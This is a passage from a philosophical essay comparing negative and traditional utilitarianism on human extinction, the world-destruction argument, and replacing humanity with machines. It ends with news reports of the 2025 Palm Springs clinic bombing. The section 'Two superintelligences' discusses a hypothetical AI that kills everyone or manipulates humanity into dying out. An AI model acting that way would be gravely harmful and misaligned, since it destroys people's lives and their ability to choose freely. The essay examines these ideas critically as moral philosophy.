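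### If only humans disappear

Existing animals are a more immediate concern than new life emerging from slime. If humans died out and other species survived, total suffering could rise.

Suffering would fall in one respect, because farming would end. Knutsson reports that the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

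| Animals | Shields | Norwood |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler (meat) chickens | −8 | 3 |
| Caged laying hens | −7 | −8 |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Dairy cattle | 0 | 4 |
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |

Shields also gave fish a score of −7. These scores are the judgements of only two experts, who disagree by 11 points about broiler chickens. But the most numerous animals mostly have very low scores, and Knutsson, who has studied the industry, thinks Norwood's scores in particular are too high. For a strict negative utilitarian, ending farming could be a larger benefit than ending human suffering.

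However, Knutsson expects that human extinction would leave room for more wild animals, and he thinks their lives generally go badly too. Many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, and wild animals also face hunger, disease, injury and violence. The amount of suffering would depend largely on which species moved in. A few deer on an abandoned chicken farm might suffer less than the chickens did, but a pond full of frogs that each lay thousands of eggs could easily contain more suffering than the farm did, if tadpoles can suffer.

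Human extinction would also remove the only species that might one day help wild animals on purpose. Knutsson treats this as a negative utilitarian reason against extinction, but its weight depends on what people would actually do. Benatar thinks it would be better if every sentient species died out, but he sees nothing in the human track record to suggest that people greatly reduce suffering. Häyry doubts that trying to limit births among wild animals would do any good, at least until people know more about the effects.

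The possibility of space travel makes the total even harder to estimate. Humans who settled other planets might multiply suffering there, and human extinction would prevent this. But they might also reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere, or settle planets that aliens would otherwise have filled with more of it. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides and does not try to decide which are stronger. A strict negative utilitarian can therefore be certain that an empty universe would be better than human survival and still not know whether human extinction would be an improvement.

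### Can frustration be bad if nobody feels it?

The machines' own existence has counted neither for nor against them so far, because they feel nothing. This changes if what matters is whether preferences are satisfied or frustrated.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that the value of a world depends entirely on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He argues that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having it, a view he calls antifrustrationism. In a line quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." This view has some appeal. If you suddenly started wanting a particular pebble on Mars to stay where it is, and it did, you would hardly be better off.

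The view has a simple consequence. Compare three situations that are otherwise identical:

- A: Anna wants to see the sea, and she sees it.
- B: Anna wants to see the sea, and she never does.
- C: Anna has no wish to see the sea.

Satisfying a preference is better than frustrating it. According to antifrustrationism, satisfying a preference is exactly as good as never having it. Never having a preference is therefore better than having one that is frustrated. An extra preference can make the world worse if it is frustrated, but it can never make the world better.

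Negative preference utilitarians turn antifrustrationism, an axiology, into a rule to minimise the number of frustrated preferences. In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) examines several versions of the more usual negative utilitarianism, which is based on pain and pleasure, and rejects them all, but concludes that two versions based on preferences deserve further study.

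Now suppose that a machine civilization has 1,000 preferences, that they all matter equally, and that it manages to satisfy 990 of them.

| What counts | Non-conscious civilization | Empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Felt suffering only | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated preferences | +980 | 0 |
| Frustrated preferences only | −10 | 0 |

If satisfied preferences add value, a civilization of non-conscious machines is better than an empty universe, even though none of the machines enjoys its success. If only frustration counts, as antifrustrationists believe, the empty universe is better unless the machines never fail at anything, in which case the two are equal. Such a perfect record is hard to imagine for a society that plans and builds.

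Antifrustrationism could also reverse the ranking of machines and humans. A machine civilization spread over a thousand planets might have far more frustrated preferences than humanity ever had. It would then be worse than human survival even though nobody in it suffers, and growth would usually make it worse. Anyone who wants machines to replace humanity because machines would not suffer must therefore assume that unfelt frustration does not matter, or that the machines would have less of it.

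The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight published critiques of antifrustrationism, including one by Arrhenius. An obvious difficulty is that a single frustrated wish makes an otherwise perfect life worse than no life, as a pinprick does in Benatar's theory. By the same reasoning, a machine civilization that achieved everything it attempted for a million years, except that it built one bridge slightly too short, would be worse than a lifeless universe. This is very hard to believe when nobody minds about the bridge.

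Some people hold a similar view about new preferences without accepting all of Fehige's theory. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* describes views on which satisfying the interests of existing children is good, or at least less bad, but creating new interests and then satisfying them does not improve the world. Such a view would give us a reason to help existing machines that have preferences, but no reason to build more of them.

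### Do the machines want anything?

This depends on whether a machine without experience can have the kind of preference that matters. On some definitions it can. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a pro-attitude, such as a want or a wish, as satisfied if and only if the world matches it. This definition doesn't require anyone to feel satisfied or to know that the world matches. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful and he isn't, her preference is frustrated even if she never finds out.

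Many people think that the deceived woman is worse off even if she stays cheerful all her life. If they are right, frustration can be bad without being felt. One can accept this and still deny that frustration is bad for machines that have no experiences. The distinction may seem arbitrary, but the woman is a conscious person whose marriage matters to her, and we can explain what is wrong with the deception by describing what she cares about. We cannot explain the machines' frustration this way, because they have no feelings about anything.

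An antifrustrationist who doesn't think an unmet target is bad for a thermostat needs a further condition for what counts as a real preference. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees, but someone leaves a window open all winter and the room never gets warm enough. The thermostat's target is unmet, but few people would think anything bad has happened to the thermostat.

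A system might have real preferences if it is complex enough to form beliefs, compare plans and change its mind when it learns something new. A machine civilization could easily meet this condition, and the empty universe would then be better. Another possible condition is that wanting something involves some experience of wanting it, like the felt cravings in Gloor's theory. The machines would then have no preferences, and the civilization and the empty universe would remain tied. The second condition seems more plausible as an account of what makes frustration bad. Adding steps to a thermostat's calculations makes it better at keeping a room warm, but it is unclear at what point this would also make a cold room bad for it.

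In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) asks what is bad for a person if satisfied desires are good for them. On the frustration view, which he thinks is more plausible than others have supposed, it is bad not to get what one wants. On the aversion view, it is bad to get what one is averse to. The difference could matter for machines, because if they could want things without being averse to anything, the aversion view would imply that nothing is bad for them, however often they fail to get what they want. But a machine that steers away from cliffs behaves as if it were averse to falling, so we would again have to decide whether behaviour is enough for aversion.

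Replacing preferences with needs does not avoid this problem. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to concern frustrated needs, partly to avoid the implication that people must end all sentient life. In one sense, a machine needs electricity and a plant needs water. Most people would say these needs matter only because someone depends on the machine or the plant, or because the plant might be able to feel. If so, a non-conscious civilization has no needs of its own that matter.

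Even if the machines do have preferences, they might be able to avoid frustrating them. *Two Ways to Satisfy* points out that one can make preferences and the world match by changing either of them. If Ann would rather have an apple than a banana, preference utilitarians normally want us to give her the apple and leave her tastes alone. But a machine could change its own preferences, deleting a goal as soon as it became hopeless. For an antifrustrationist, having no preference is as good as having a satisfied one, so the deletion would make nothing worse unless the machine also preferred to keep its goals. A civilization that always did this in time would have no frustrated preferences, so it would again tie with the empty universe.

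If unfelt frustration counts at all, it should also count after the person has died, and this may give antifrustrationists a reason to prefer the machines. Many people want a book or a garden to outlast them, or want someone to finish a proof they couldn't. Most of these wishes would go unfulfilled in an empty universe, but machines that kept the books and finished the proofs would satisfy some of them. Other people would hate the idea of machines inheriting the Earth, so even this reason depends on what the dead had wanted.

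An antifrustrationist who worries about life returning would have to weigh the guardian's frustrated preferences against the suffering it prevents. The best guardian would be the smallest one that could reliably prevent that suffering, perhaps a few machines with very few goals, which they almost always achieve. These machines would be better than an unguarded planet, though they would hardly amount to a civilization.

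## Does negative utilitarianism approve of destroying the world?

Negative utilitarianism, in its usual form, is a theory of right action as well as a ranking of outcomes. An act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less suffering. Someone who accepts this rule and ranks a world without experience above human survival seems to have a duty to bring that world about, even by killing everyone. Critics often take this implication to refute the theory.

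### Smart's ruler

Smart made the objection in a two-page note in 1958, using an example he admitted was fanciful. A ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die. Using it would prevent that suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart assumes we would call this wicked. A traditional utilitarian can explain why, because many of the victims would have enjoyed the rest of their lives.

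The argument applies even if life is good on balance, and it does not require predicting how later generations will fare, since one future toothache among the living is enough. It does assume that the weapon leaves no extra suffering behind. Because the weapon kills only humans, the fate of wild animals could change the result, although Smart remarks in passing that the ruler would save the animals too.

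Smart applies the same reasoning to single murders. If only suffering counts, a painless death benefits the victim, and those who cared about him should be glad his troubles are over. A family might lose its breadwinner, and society might fall into chaos if anybody could kill, but Smart suggests the state could solve these problems by licensing murders. The killing would not have to be painless, because a stab in the back causes less suffering than a lifetime of illness and toothache.

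Smart then considers Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny, since the ruler certainly looks like a tyrant. He answers that these principles are not basic. We resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and after the ruler has acted there is no long run. If Popper insisted that the principles were basic, they would conflict with the duty to minimise suffering. Smart thinks anyone who took that duty seriously would have to put it first and regard the "benevolent world-exploder" as the saviour of mankind.

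That last step is weak because a person with several basic principles must decide which takes priority when they conflict, and Popper could take suffering very seriously while still putting the ban on tyranny first here. The example works only against people who think suffering is all that matters, or that it overrides everything else. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) endorsed his brother's argument but allowed that somebody might find negative utilitarianism attractive enough to accept it anyway.

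In a footnote, R. N. Smart suggests another reason to condemn the ruler. Conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deny the unborn their chance to "drink the daylight", a phrase he takes from South Sea Pidgin. He admits that the metaphysics of this feeling are odd. Benatar would say that people who never exist are not deprived of anything. One could avoid that difficulty by saying that experience makes the world better, whoever has it. Human survival could then rank above a non-conscious civilization even if human life contained more suffering than happiness, because the civilization would lack something valuable. Smart doubts that this idea fits into a utilitarian theory, and he does not develop it.

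According to *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made the main argument in 1955, against his own view. Hedenius believed that some evils are so bad that no good can make up for them, much as lexical threshold negative utilitarians do. On such a view, a toothache would not justify the ruler's act, but a single sufficiently terrible future life might.

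Many philosophers have repeated the objection since then, including Ord and Tännsjö. Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since a short period of violence could prevent far more suffering later. Knutsson thinks phrases like this have done much to damage the theory by making its supporters seem like dangerous fanatics.

### Knutsson's five cases

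Most of these critics prefer some other theory that judges acts by their results, usually traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson's main claim is that traditional utilitarians have the same problem, because they too must sometimes approve of killing everyone. He describes five cases, and in each the killing is painless or we can suppose it is.

| Case | If nobody acts | What somebody can do | Who must approve |
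|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Life continues, with suffering in it | Kill all humans or all sentient beings | Negative utilitarians |
| Paradise with Suffering | A paradise continues, with perhaps only mild, brief suffering | Kill everyone | Negative utilitarians |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Future suffering exceeds future happiness | Kill all humans or all sentient beings | Traditional utilitarians |
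| Suboptimal Earth | Life continues | Kill everyone and create beings with more well-being in total | Traditional utilitarians |
| Suboptimal Paradise | A paradise continues, with no suffering | Kill everyone and create beings with more well-being in total | Traditional utilitarians |

In 1989, J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if, like Schopenhauer, they thought that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that a weaker condition is enough. Everyone alive now could be happy, as long as the future as a whole was bad. Suppose present people can expect 100 units more happiness than suffering, while their descendants can expect 150 units more suffering than happiness. The total is −50, which is worse than the zero that would result from killing everyone today.

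However, even when both theories favour an end to humanity, a traditional utilitarian has a reason to let people live out their lives. Persuading them to have no children would avoid the −150 and keep the +100. A strict negative utilitarian would still prefer immediate, painless killing, since the people alive today would otherwise suffer during the rest of their lives.

The last two cases in the table involve replacement. In *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, Jamieson (1984) discussed an argument about painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. According to the argument, traditional utilitarians must permit this because total happiness would stay the same. If the new people would be slightly happier, and no other act would have a better result, the killing becomes a duty. Jamieson reported that many philosophers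 had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this argument. Knutsson finds that the academic literature has barely mentioned it since, while authors keep citing Smart's argument.

The argument starts from a preference that many people find harmless. J. J. C. Smart says he cannot help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. A person who shares this preference and judges acts only by their results must also approve of killing the million if that were the only way to get the two million. Replacement becomes a duty only when the two populations compete for something, such as space or energy, because if there were room for everyone, killing the first million would waste their happiness.

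### Machines that feel joy and machines that feel nothing

Knutsson includes sentient machines among the possible replacements, and Tännsjö has described such a future with enthusiasm. In a 2016 Swedish newspaper article, which Knutsson quotes in his own translation, Tännsjö writes that it is good for each of us to die and make room for new people who see the world with fresh eyes. He then supposes that we could make way for wiser, more peaceful beings with far better lives. He guesses that these would first be genetically improved beings and later artificial intelligences, and he asks the reader to imagine a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot".

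Tännsjö does not say that anyone should kill people to achieve this, and he may mean a slow and peaceful succession. But if the robots are as happy as he imagines, traditional utilitarianism gives him no basic objection to a violent one, except for the pain it would cause. Yet he also appears to accept Smart's argument as a reason not to give suffering absolute priority.

Machines might compete with people for resources and use them more efficiently. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers artificial minds that could benefit enormously from small amounts of resources. It warns that failing to respect their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical essay against utilitarianism, argues that if machines could feel more pleasure per watt than humans, every watt used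 for a human would reduce total well-being. One proposed compromise gives the machines 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. The essay objects that a utilitarian forced to choose between the two groups would still choose the machines. This describes the theory fairly, since by the total view alone even the 0.01% is a small waste.

All of this depends on the machines being conscious. Suppose that the choice is between human survival and three kinds of machine civilization, with these invented amounts of happiness and suffering:

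| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Traditional value | Strict negative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 500 | 200 | +300 | −200 |
| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joyful machines that sometimes suffer | 900 | 400 | +500 | −400 |
| Joyful machines that never suffer | 900 | 0 | +900 | 0 |

Traditional utilitarians would approve of replacing humans with joyful machines, whether or not the machines sometimes suffer, but would regard replacing humans with machines that feel nothing as a terrible loss. Strict negative utilitarians would approve of machines that feel nothing and would consider joyful machines that never suffer exactly as good. They would reject joyful machines that sometimes suffer, because suffering would double.

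Traditional and strict negative utilitarians therefore have to guard against opposite mistakes. If Tännsjö's robots behaved blissfully but turned out to feel nothing, a traditional utilitarian would have exchanged 300 units of value for zero, while a strict negative utilitarian would have lost nothing. A strict negative utilitarian has to worry instead about successors who were supposed to feel nothing but in fact suffer.

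The figures also complicate Knutsson's last case, the paradise with no suffering. He presents it as a problem for traditional utilitarians, and strict negative utilitarians have no duty to kill anyone there. But killing everyone painlessly would also leave zero suffering, so by the strict criterion it would be right too, even if the ruler did it on a whim. Lexical negative utilitarians could forbid this, because they compare happiness when suffering is equal. They would then have to approve of killing everyone in the paradise if happier beings who also never suffered could take their place, so they are vulnerable to both kinds of objection.

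### Can a utilitarian accept the conclusion?

Knutsson considers several ways of defending the two theories. The simplest is to accept that killing everyone would be right in the case described, and deny that this is so hard to believe. Tännsjö takes this approach to the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one. He thinks the surgeon ought to kill, provided there are no bad side effects. He says that if we recoil from this, it is because evolution made us reluctant to kill directly with physical force, and that whether a killer uses physical force has no moral importance.

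Knutsson discusses this explanation in an appendix he cut from the published paper, and says he knows of no argument that it helps one theory more than the other. It does not seem to explain much of our horror at Smart's ruler, who never touches anybody. If that horror came only from the thought of physical force, it should fade when the weapon is remote and painless, and for most people it probably doesn't.

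Traditional utilitarians might also say that we fail to grasp how happy the successors would be, and negative utilitarians could say that we fail to grasp how much people would suffer if life went on. Knutsson replies that either side can make such a claim equally well, and that one can restate every case with a small population and ordinary levels of well-being.

Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can make their conclusion more acceptable by pointing to how badly many humans and animals fare already, and to how much worse things could become. He quotes the historian Edward Peters, who wrote that the torture methods of the late twentieth century cause a range and intensity of pain far beyond those of earlier times. Knutsson also says that killing to prevent something terrible is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. A person may put down a badly injured animal, and a police officer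 may shoot somebody about to commit murder, but there is no such familiar defence for killing people to make room for happier ones.

He is right that preventing harm usually justifies more than providing benefits does. But in his examples, the injured animal is better off dead and the officer shoots the attacker. Most of the ruler's victims in Smart's case want to go on living and threaten nobody, so the ruler is more like an officer who shoots bystanders because some of their grandchildren will be unhappy.

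Knutsson also denies that anybody has positive well-being, which gives him another reason to think the ruler would destroy less than it seems. He reports that even his own major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. Readers who do not recognise their own lives in this will think the ruler destroys a great deal.

Traditional utilitarians might reply that they at least approve of killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count possible situations, but a partial comparison is possible without counting. If the victims will not be replaced, traditional utilitarians approve only when future suffering would exceed future happiness. Strict negative utilitarians approve whenever the future would contain any suffering, which includes all of those cases as well as cases where life would be good on balance. Traditional utilitarians therefore have an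 advantage when there is no replacement. They lose it when replacements are available, because they, unlike strict negative utilitarians, approve of replacing humanity with beings who suffer more if the added happiness outweighs the added suffering.

### Would killing everyone ever have the best results?

Utilitarians often say that the horrible act in a thought experiment would almost never have the best results in real life. Negative utilitarians can point out that after an attempt to destroy the world, suffering animals might multiply or evolve again, and that negative utilitarians achieve more by cooperating with people who have other values. Häyry adds in a footnote to *Exit Duty Generator* that an attempt could be doomed to fail and increase suffering, in which case a utilitarian who knew the odds would not make it. A traditional utilitarian who wanted to replace humanity would similarly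 risk preventing vast amounts of happiness or creating vast numbers of miserable beings.

Knutsson also describes a more exotic argument, based on a theory of choice in which a person's decision counts as evidence about what similar people decide elsewhere. In a very large universe, many agents with different values may face similar choices. If a utilitarian decides to kill everyone on Earth, she should think it slightly more likely that those agents will do things she considers terrible. With enough agents and high enough stakes, that increase in probability could outweigh everything on Earth. Knutsson sees no reason why this argument would help one theory more than the other.

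His rough judgement is that killing everyone without replacement is about as likely to become the best act under negative utilitarianism as killing and replacing everyone is under traditional utilitarianism. He does not claim to have settled the matter, and mainly wants people who believe negative utilitarianism is more dangerous in practice to explain why.

In *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?*, Richard Ngo (2019) asked utilitarians whether they accepted the conclusion of Suboptimal Earth. One commenter, who sympathizes with theories that judge acts by their results but is not a utilitarian, answered that only extreme certainty in a single theory could lead anyone to act this way. He thought it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing people one galaxy out of billions. Knutsson replied by imagining a dictator powerful enough to ignore everyone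 else's wishes. If killing and replacing everyone would have the best results, it would be right under traditional utilitarianism, even if the dictator had never heard of the theory.

The commenter answered that everyone else would have good reason to keep such a dictator from gaining power, and even more reason if the dictator were a negative utilitarian, because negative utilitarians do not count anyone's life as good in itself, however much that person values it. This seems to me a real difference between the theories.

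A traditional utilitarian can justify killing people who are happy on balance only if something better exists to replace humanity. A strict negative utilitarian needs no replacement, so the only reasons not to kill anyone are the side effects of killing.

The appeal to practice is relevant if critics mean that negative utilitarianism is a dangerous guide, but it doesn't answer the charge that the theory is false, because Smart stipulates that the weapon works. It also gives the ruler an odd reason for restraint, since it condemns killing everyone only because something might go wrong.

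### Rules against killing

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended indirect act-utilitarianism. On this view, an act is right only if it has the best results, but people usually achieve better results by keeping firm moral rules and developing a decent character than by calculating in each case. Someone with such a character would not seriously consider killing everyone.

Knutsson thinks appealing to rules and character fails as a defence of either theory. If killing everyone would have the best results, it is still the right act on these theories, and the rules only make a good person unlikely to do it. The best character may also vary from person to person. It might be best for most people to have an absolute aversion to killing, but for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to kill when vast amounts of well-being are at stake. And if utilitarians should ever set the rules aside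 and calculate, they should presumably do so when the whole future depends on the choice.

A utilitarian could add that people tend to find out when someone is willing to kill them all, and would then stop cooperating with that person. But this applies equally to someone who would kill everyone to make way for happier successors.

J. J. C. Smart rejects negative utilitarianism as a basic principle but recommends "remove misery first" as a rule of thumb for traditional utilitarians. He argues that we can usually do the most good by relieving misery, and that people agree about misery more readily than about happiness. Mill and Bentham might disagree about whether poetry is better than the game of pushpin, but both would choose a visit to the dentist over chronic toothache. Because traditional utilitarians also aim at happiness, they can drop the rule when following it would mean destroying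 everything worth having. If a negative utilitarian adopts a rule against killing, however, their basic theory may favour breaking it.

### Are the rival theories any better off?

Knutsson's comparison is more successful than his attempts to soften the conclusion. Traditional utilitarians cannot reject negative utilitarianism as false because it would approve of killing everyone in some imaginary case, since their own theory would too. Knutsson expects the same of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. It can also be true of theories that count things other than results. He imagines one that values well-being and beauty and also requires people to be courageous. It would approve of a courageous person destroying the world to make a happier and more beautiful one.

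In Gustafsson's main example against negative utilitarians alone, nobody dies early, and everyone lives equally long in both outcomes. In outcome A, each person enjoys a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person suffers a century of torture, and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a strict negative utilitarian who adds up suffering must choose B if the population exceeds a trillion.

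The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that negative utilitarians who refuse to let pinpricks add up to torture can choose A. It also offers a case against traditional utilitarians, with two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone spends a century in a neutral state. In the second, one person is tortured for the whole century, while each of the others has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure at the end. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture, so a traditional utilitarian must choose the second outcome. Both examples are uncomfortable, largely because they add up tiny experiences across huge populations. They suggest that Knutsson's point extends beyond killing, though they do not show that the two theories are equally plausible.

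The comparison also doesn't count against a large group of other theories. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can condemn the ruler in all five cases, because he would violate billions of rights whether he left behind an empty planet, a civilization of unfeeling machines or blissful robots. For such a person, the problem that traditional and negative utilitarianism share is a reason to reject both. Knutsson does not deny this. His argument is for people who are already attracted to theories of the utilitarian kind and are choosing between them.

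Some beliefs in rights offer less protection than others. In the discussion that Ngo started, Knutsson points out that some people who reject utilitarianism still think killing can be right for a great enough goal. If they also believe that the far future matters enormously, they may give little weight to the few billion people alive now. A view that includes a right against killing escapes the objection only if that right holds even when the stakes are astronomical.

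### Häyry's second need

Another participant in the same discussion imagined that nearly everyone had become a utilitarian and settled the universe, and that somebody then invented beings with greater well-being. The existing people could choose to let these beings replace them. Someone replied that if everybody really agreed, objecting to the outcome would be worse than accepting it. Much of the horror of Knutsson's cases apparently comes from nobody asking the victims.

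Häyry tries to build their consent into negative utilitarianism. He recognises two fundamental needs, the need not to suffer and the need to direct one's own life. Frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first, and it is bad independently of any suffering it causes. Happiness still counts for nothing. To find out whether anyone has a duty, he asks a series of questions:

1. Does something frustrate one of these needs?
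2. Can the one affected direct their own life, either as an individual or as part of a group with a shared will?
3. Have they accepted the frustration?
4. If not, can they prevent it themselves?
5. If they cannot, would helping them frustrate the fundamental needs of others?

If those affected accept the frustration, nobody has a duty to remove it. If they can prevent it themselves, it would be prudent to do so, but others have no positive duty to help. If they need help and helping them would make nobody else suffer, somebody has a duty to provide it. If helping them would frustrate other people's fundamental needs, the theory does not settle the case, and Häyry defers it to a wider ethical inquiry. He admits that this clause takes him outside standard utilitarianism, because it stops people from simply minimising total harm.

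Häyry uses the questions to explain why nobody may press a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish. Continued existence frustrates human needs, but humanity can choose to accept this, so the inquiry stops at the third question. Anyone who disagrees has no authority to decide for the rest. If all humans freely chose extinction, Häyry would consider their choice rational but not morally required. He is also reluctant to override sentient animals' instinct to survive, which may be a simpler form of self-direction.

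The conclusion is humane, but the third question does not quite support it. Most of the people who will suffer if humanity continues have not been born, so they have accepted nothing. When Häyry discusses parents who want children, he counts the future child's frustrated needs and defers the case. By the same reasoning, he should defer the case of the button, because existing people's wish to live would conflict with the needs of people who will suffer later, and that conflict would have to be settled in the wider inquiry. Pressing the button would probably still be wrong, but the reason would have to come from outside negative utilitarianism.

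Karim Akerma (2023), in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, argues that the second need is unnecessary because people already suffer when others override their wishes. So do many animals, such as a cow that bellows when a farmer takes her calf away. Akerma thinks Häyry has wrongly reduced suffering to physical pain, but Häyry explicitly includes anguish. They actually disagree about whether violating a wish harms anyone if nobody notices. Akerma says it does not.

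Akerma imagines a castaway who suffers on an island and writes in his diary that he wants to live. He believes that killing the castaway instantly would do no harm if nobody ever found out. He says the same about instantly ending the human race, since nobody would be left to feel pain or miss anything. It follows that killing one person during a robbery is worse than ending humanity this way, because only the robbery leaves people behind who suffer from it. Akerma calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive", but answers that intuitions are moral commonplaces that may change over time. He adds that he would not press a button to end humanity, partly because he fears it would not work.

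His criticism ends up showing why Häyry wanted a second need. If overriding people's wishes matters only when somebody feels it, then it doesn't matter when death is too sudden to feel, and Smart's ruler has again done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks a secretly deceived wife is worse off, even if she stays cheerful, already believes that a person's wishes can matter in ways she never feels. The castaway's diary is also a good reason to believe this.

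Häyry's second need changes what people may do to one another, but it has much less effect on the ranking of futures. A non-conscious civilization contains no suffering and no sentient being whose will anyone could override. If we count only how much Häyry's two needs are frustrated, such a civilization is still better than human survival.

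## If an outcome is better, may anyone bring it about?

A duty to replace humanity follows from a ranking of outcomes only if the moral comparison of two outcomes also settles how we should judge the choices that lead to them. Roberts (2025) states this premise in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* while setting out the antinatalist position, but accepts it only "for the moment". Under this premise, if extinction is the better outcome, then choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, even if the extra people would all have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

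### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the state of being extinct from the process of going extinct. The premise is a problem because the ranking of futures is about the state, while anything a person did to cause extinction would be part of the process. Nearly everyone objects to the suffering and early deaths that the process might involve. Philosophers disagree about what to add to that objection, and Torres sorts them into three families.

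Equivalence theorists think extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad, because afterwards nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. Further-loss theorists think being extinct is also bad, because of everything that would then never happen. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though most of them agree that a violent end would be terrible.

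Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. An equivalence theorist thinks the second war is worse by those 80 million deaths. Parfit thought it was much worse than that, because it also destroys the whole human future. A pro-extinctionist agrees that the extra deaths are terrible but thinks things improve once the last person has died.

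Torres holds an equivalence view, with some sympathy for the other two views, but still wants to prevent extinction because a catastrophe would involve suffering and death. Some pro-extinctionists think life is inherently bad, others object to how much misery it happens to contain, and others care mainly about the species humans destroy. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which belongs to the last group, has the motto "May we live long and die out". Torres names the Gaia Liberation Front as a rare exception because it calls for killing everyone.

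### Two superintelligences

Torres applies the three views to an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In one scenario it kills everyone within a week. In another it convinces everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is true, so people stop having children and humanity disappears over about 120 years.

| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to stop having children |
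|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people choose freely |
| Further loss | Terrible, and the lost future may be far worse than the deaths | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible process that leads to a better condition | Very good |

Further-loss theorists can consider the peaceful scenario almost as bad as the violent one. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". They thought the worst thing would be the absence of future generations.

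If the machine killed everyone instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree. Those who agree with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies might find nothing bad in it. Others would say it deprived 8 billion people of the rest of their lives.

The peaceful scenario also leaves it unclear whether people really choose extinction. Torres first imagines that the machine has a "superpower" of social manipulation, then says that equivalence theorists would presumably not object if it used good philosophical arguments. But a machine that could make people believe anything could get the whole world to agree to a bad argument. One test is whether people would still agree if they knew how the machine had chosen what to tell them. If they wouldn't, they have not really chosen extinction, even though nobody has killed them.

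### Killing and dying out

Benatar distinguishes a killing-extinction from a dying-extinction. Roughly, in the first, people are killed against their will, while in the second they die in the ordinary way and have no children to replace them. He thinks only the second is morally acceptable.

In *On Being Misinterpreted* (2025), an essay for The Philosophical Salon, Benatar gives two reasons for opposing killing. The first is that death is a serious harm, so a person who already exists has no "cost-free way out". This is also his answer to people who tell antinatalists to kill themselves. The second is that people have a right to decide for themselves when continuing to live would be worse than dying.

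Only the second reason can fully explain why Benatar forbids a killing-extinction. If death were merely a great harm, one could weigh 8 billion deaths against the harm of being born to many trillions of future people. The deaths might be the lesser harm, and there would then be a case for Smart's world-exploder killing everyone. A right against being killed would forbid this whichever harm is greater, provided the right holds even when so much is at stake. Benatar says he is not a utilitarian, so he can accept such a right.

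He also argues that people should have a legal right to have children, although he thinks having them is wrong. He compares this right to free speech, which protects even speech that is morally wrong. A dying-extinction therefore has to come from people's own decisions, not from a government ban on births.

Even a voluntary extinction might involve a lot of suffering. Torres points out that people in trouble comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world, which the last generation could not say. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks many people who knew that humanity was about to end would become despondent and lose interest in much of what now gives their lives value. The last people would also grow old with nobody younger to look after them.

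Benatar therefore allows that creating some new people might be justified so that the population shrinks gradually. Suppose that if no more children were born, 1,000 people would each suffer 50 extra units in old age, or 50,000 in total. If each generation were instead half the size of the one before, fewer than 1,000 more people would ever be born. If each suffered 30 units over a lifetime, the total would be below 30,000. The numbers are invented and leave out the hardships of the last few people, but they show how an antinatalist could favour some births.

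Machines that feel nothing could weaken this reason for having children. If they could grow food, run hospitals and nurse the old, the last generation would not need younger people for its physical care. The machines might do much less to relieve the despair that Scheffler describes, since good care may not console someone who is sad that humanity is ending.

### The Palm Springs attack

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He injured other people and died in the attack. The next day, Raza and Tucker of the Associated Press reported that the authorities said he had left "anti-pro-life" writings that seemed to express antinatalist views.

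The following month, the U.S. Department of Justice attributed the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" in a press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. It summarized this ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

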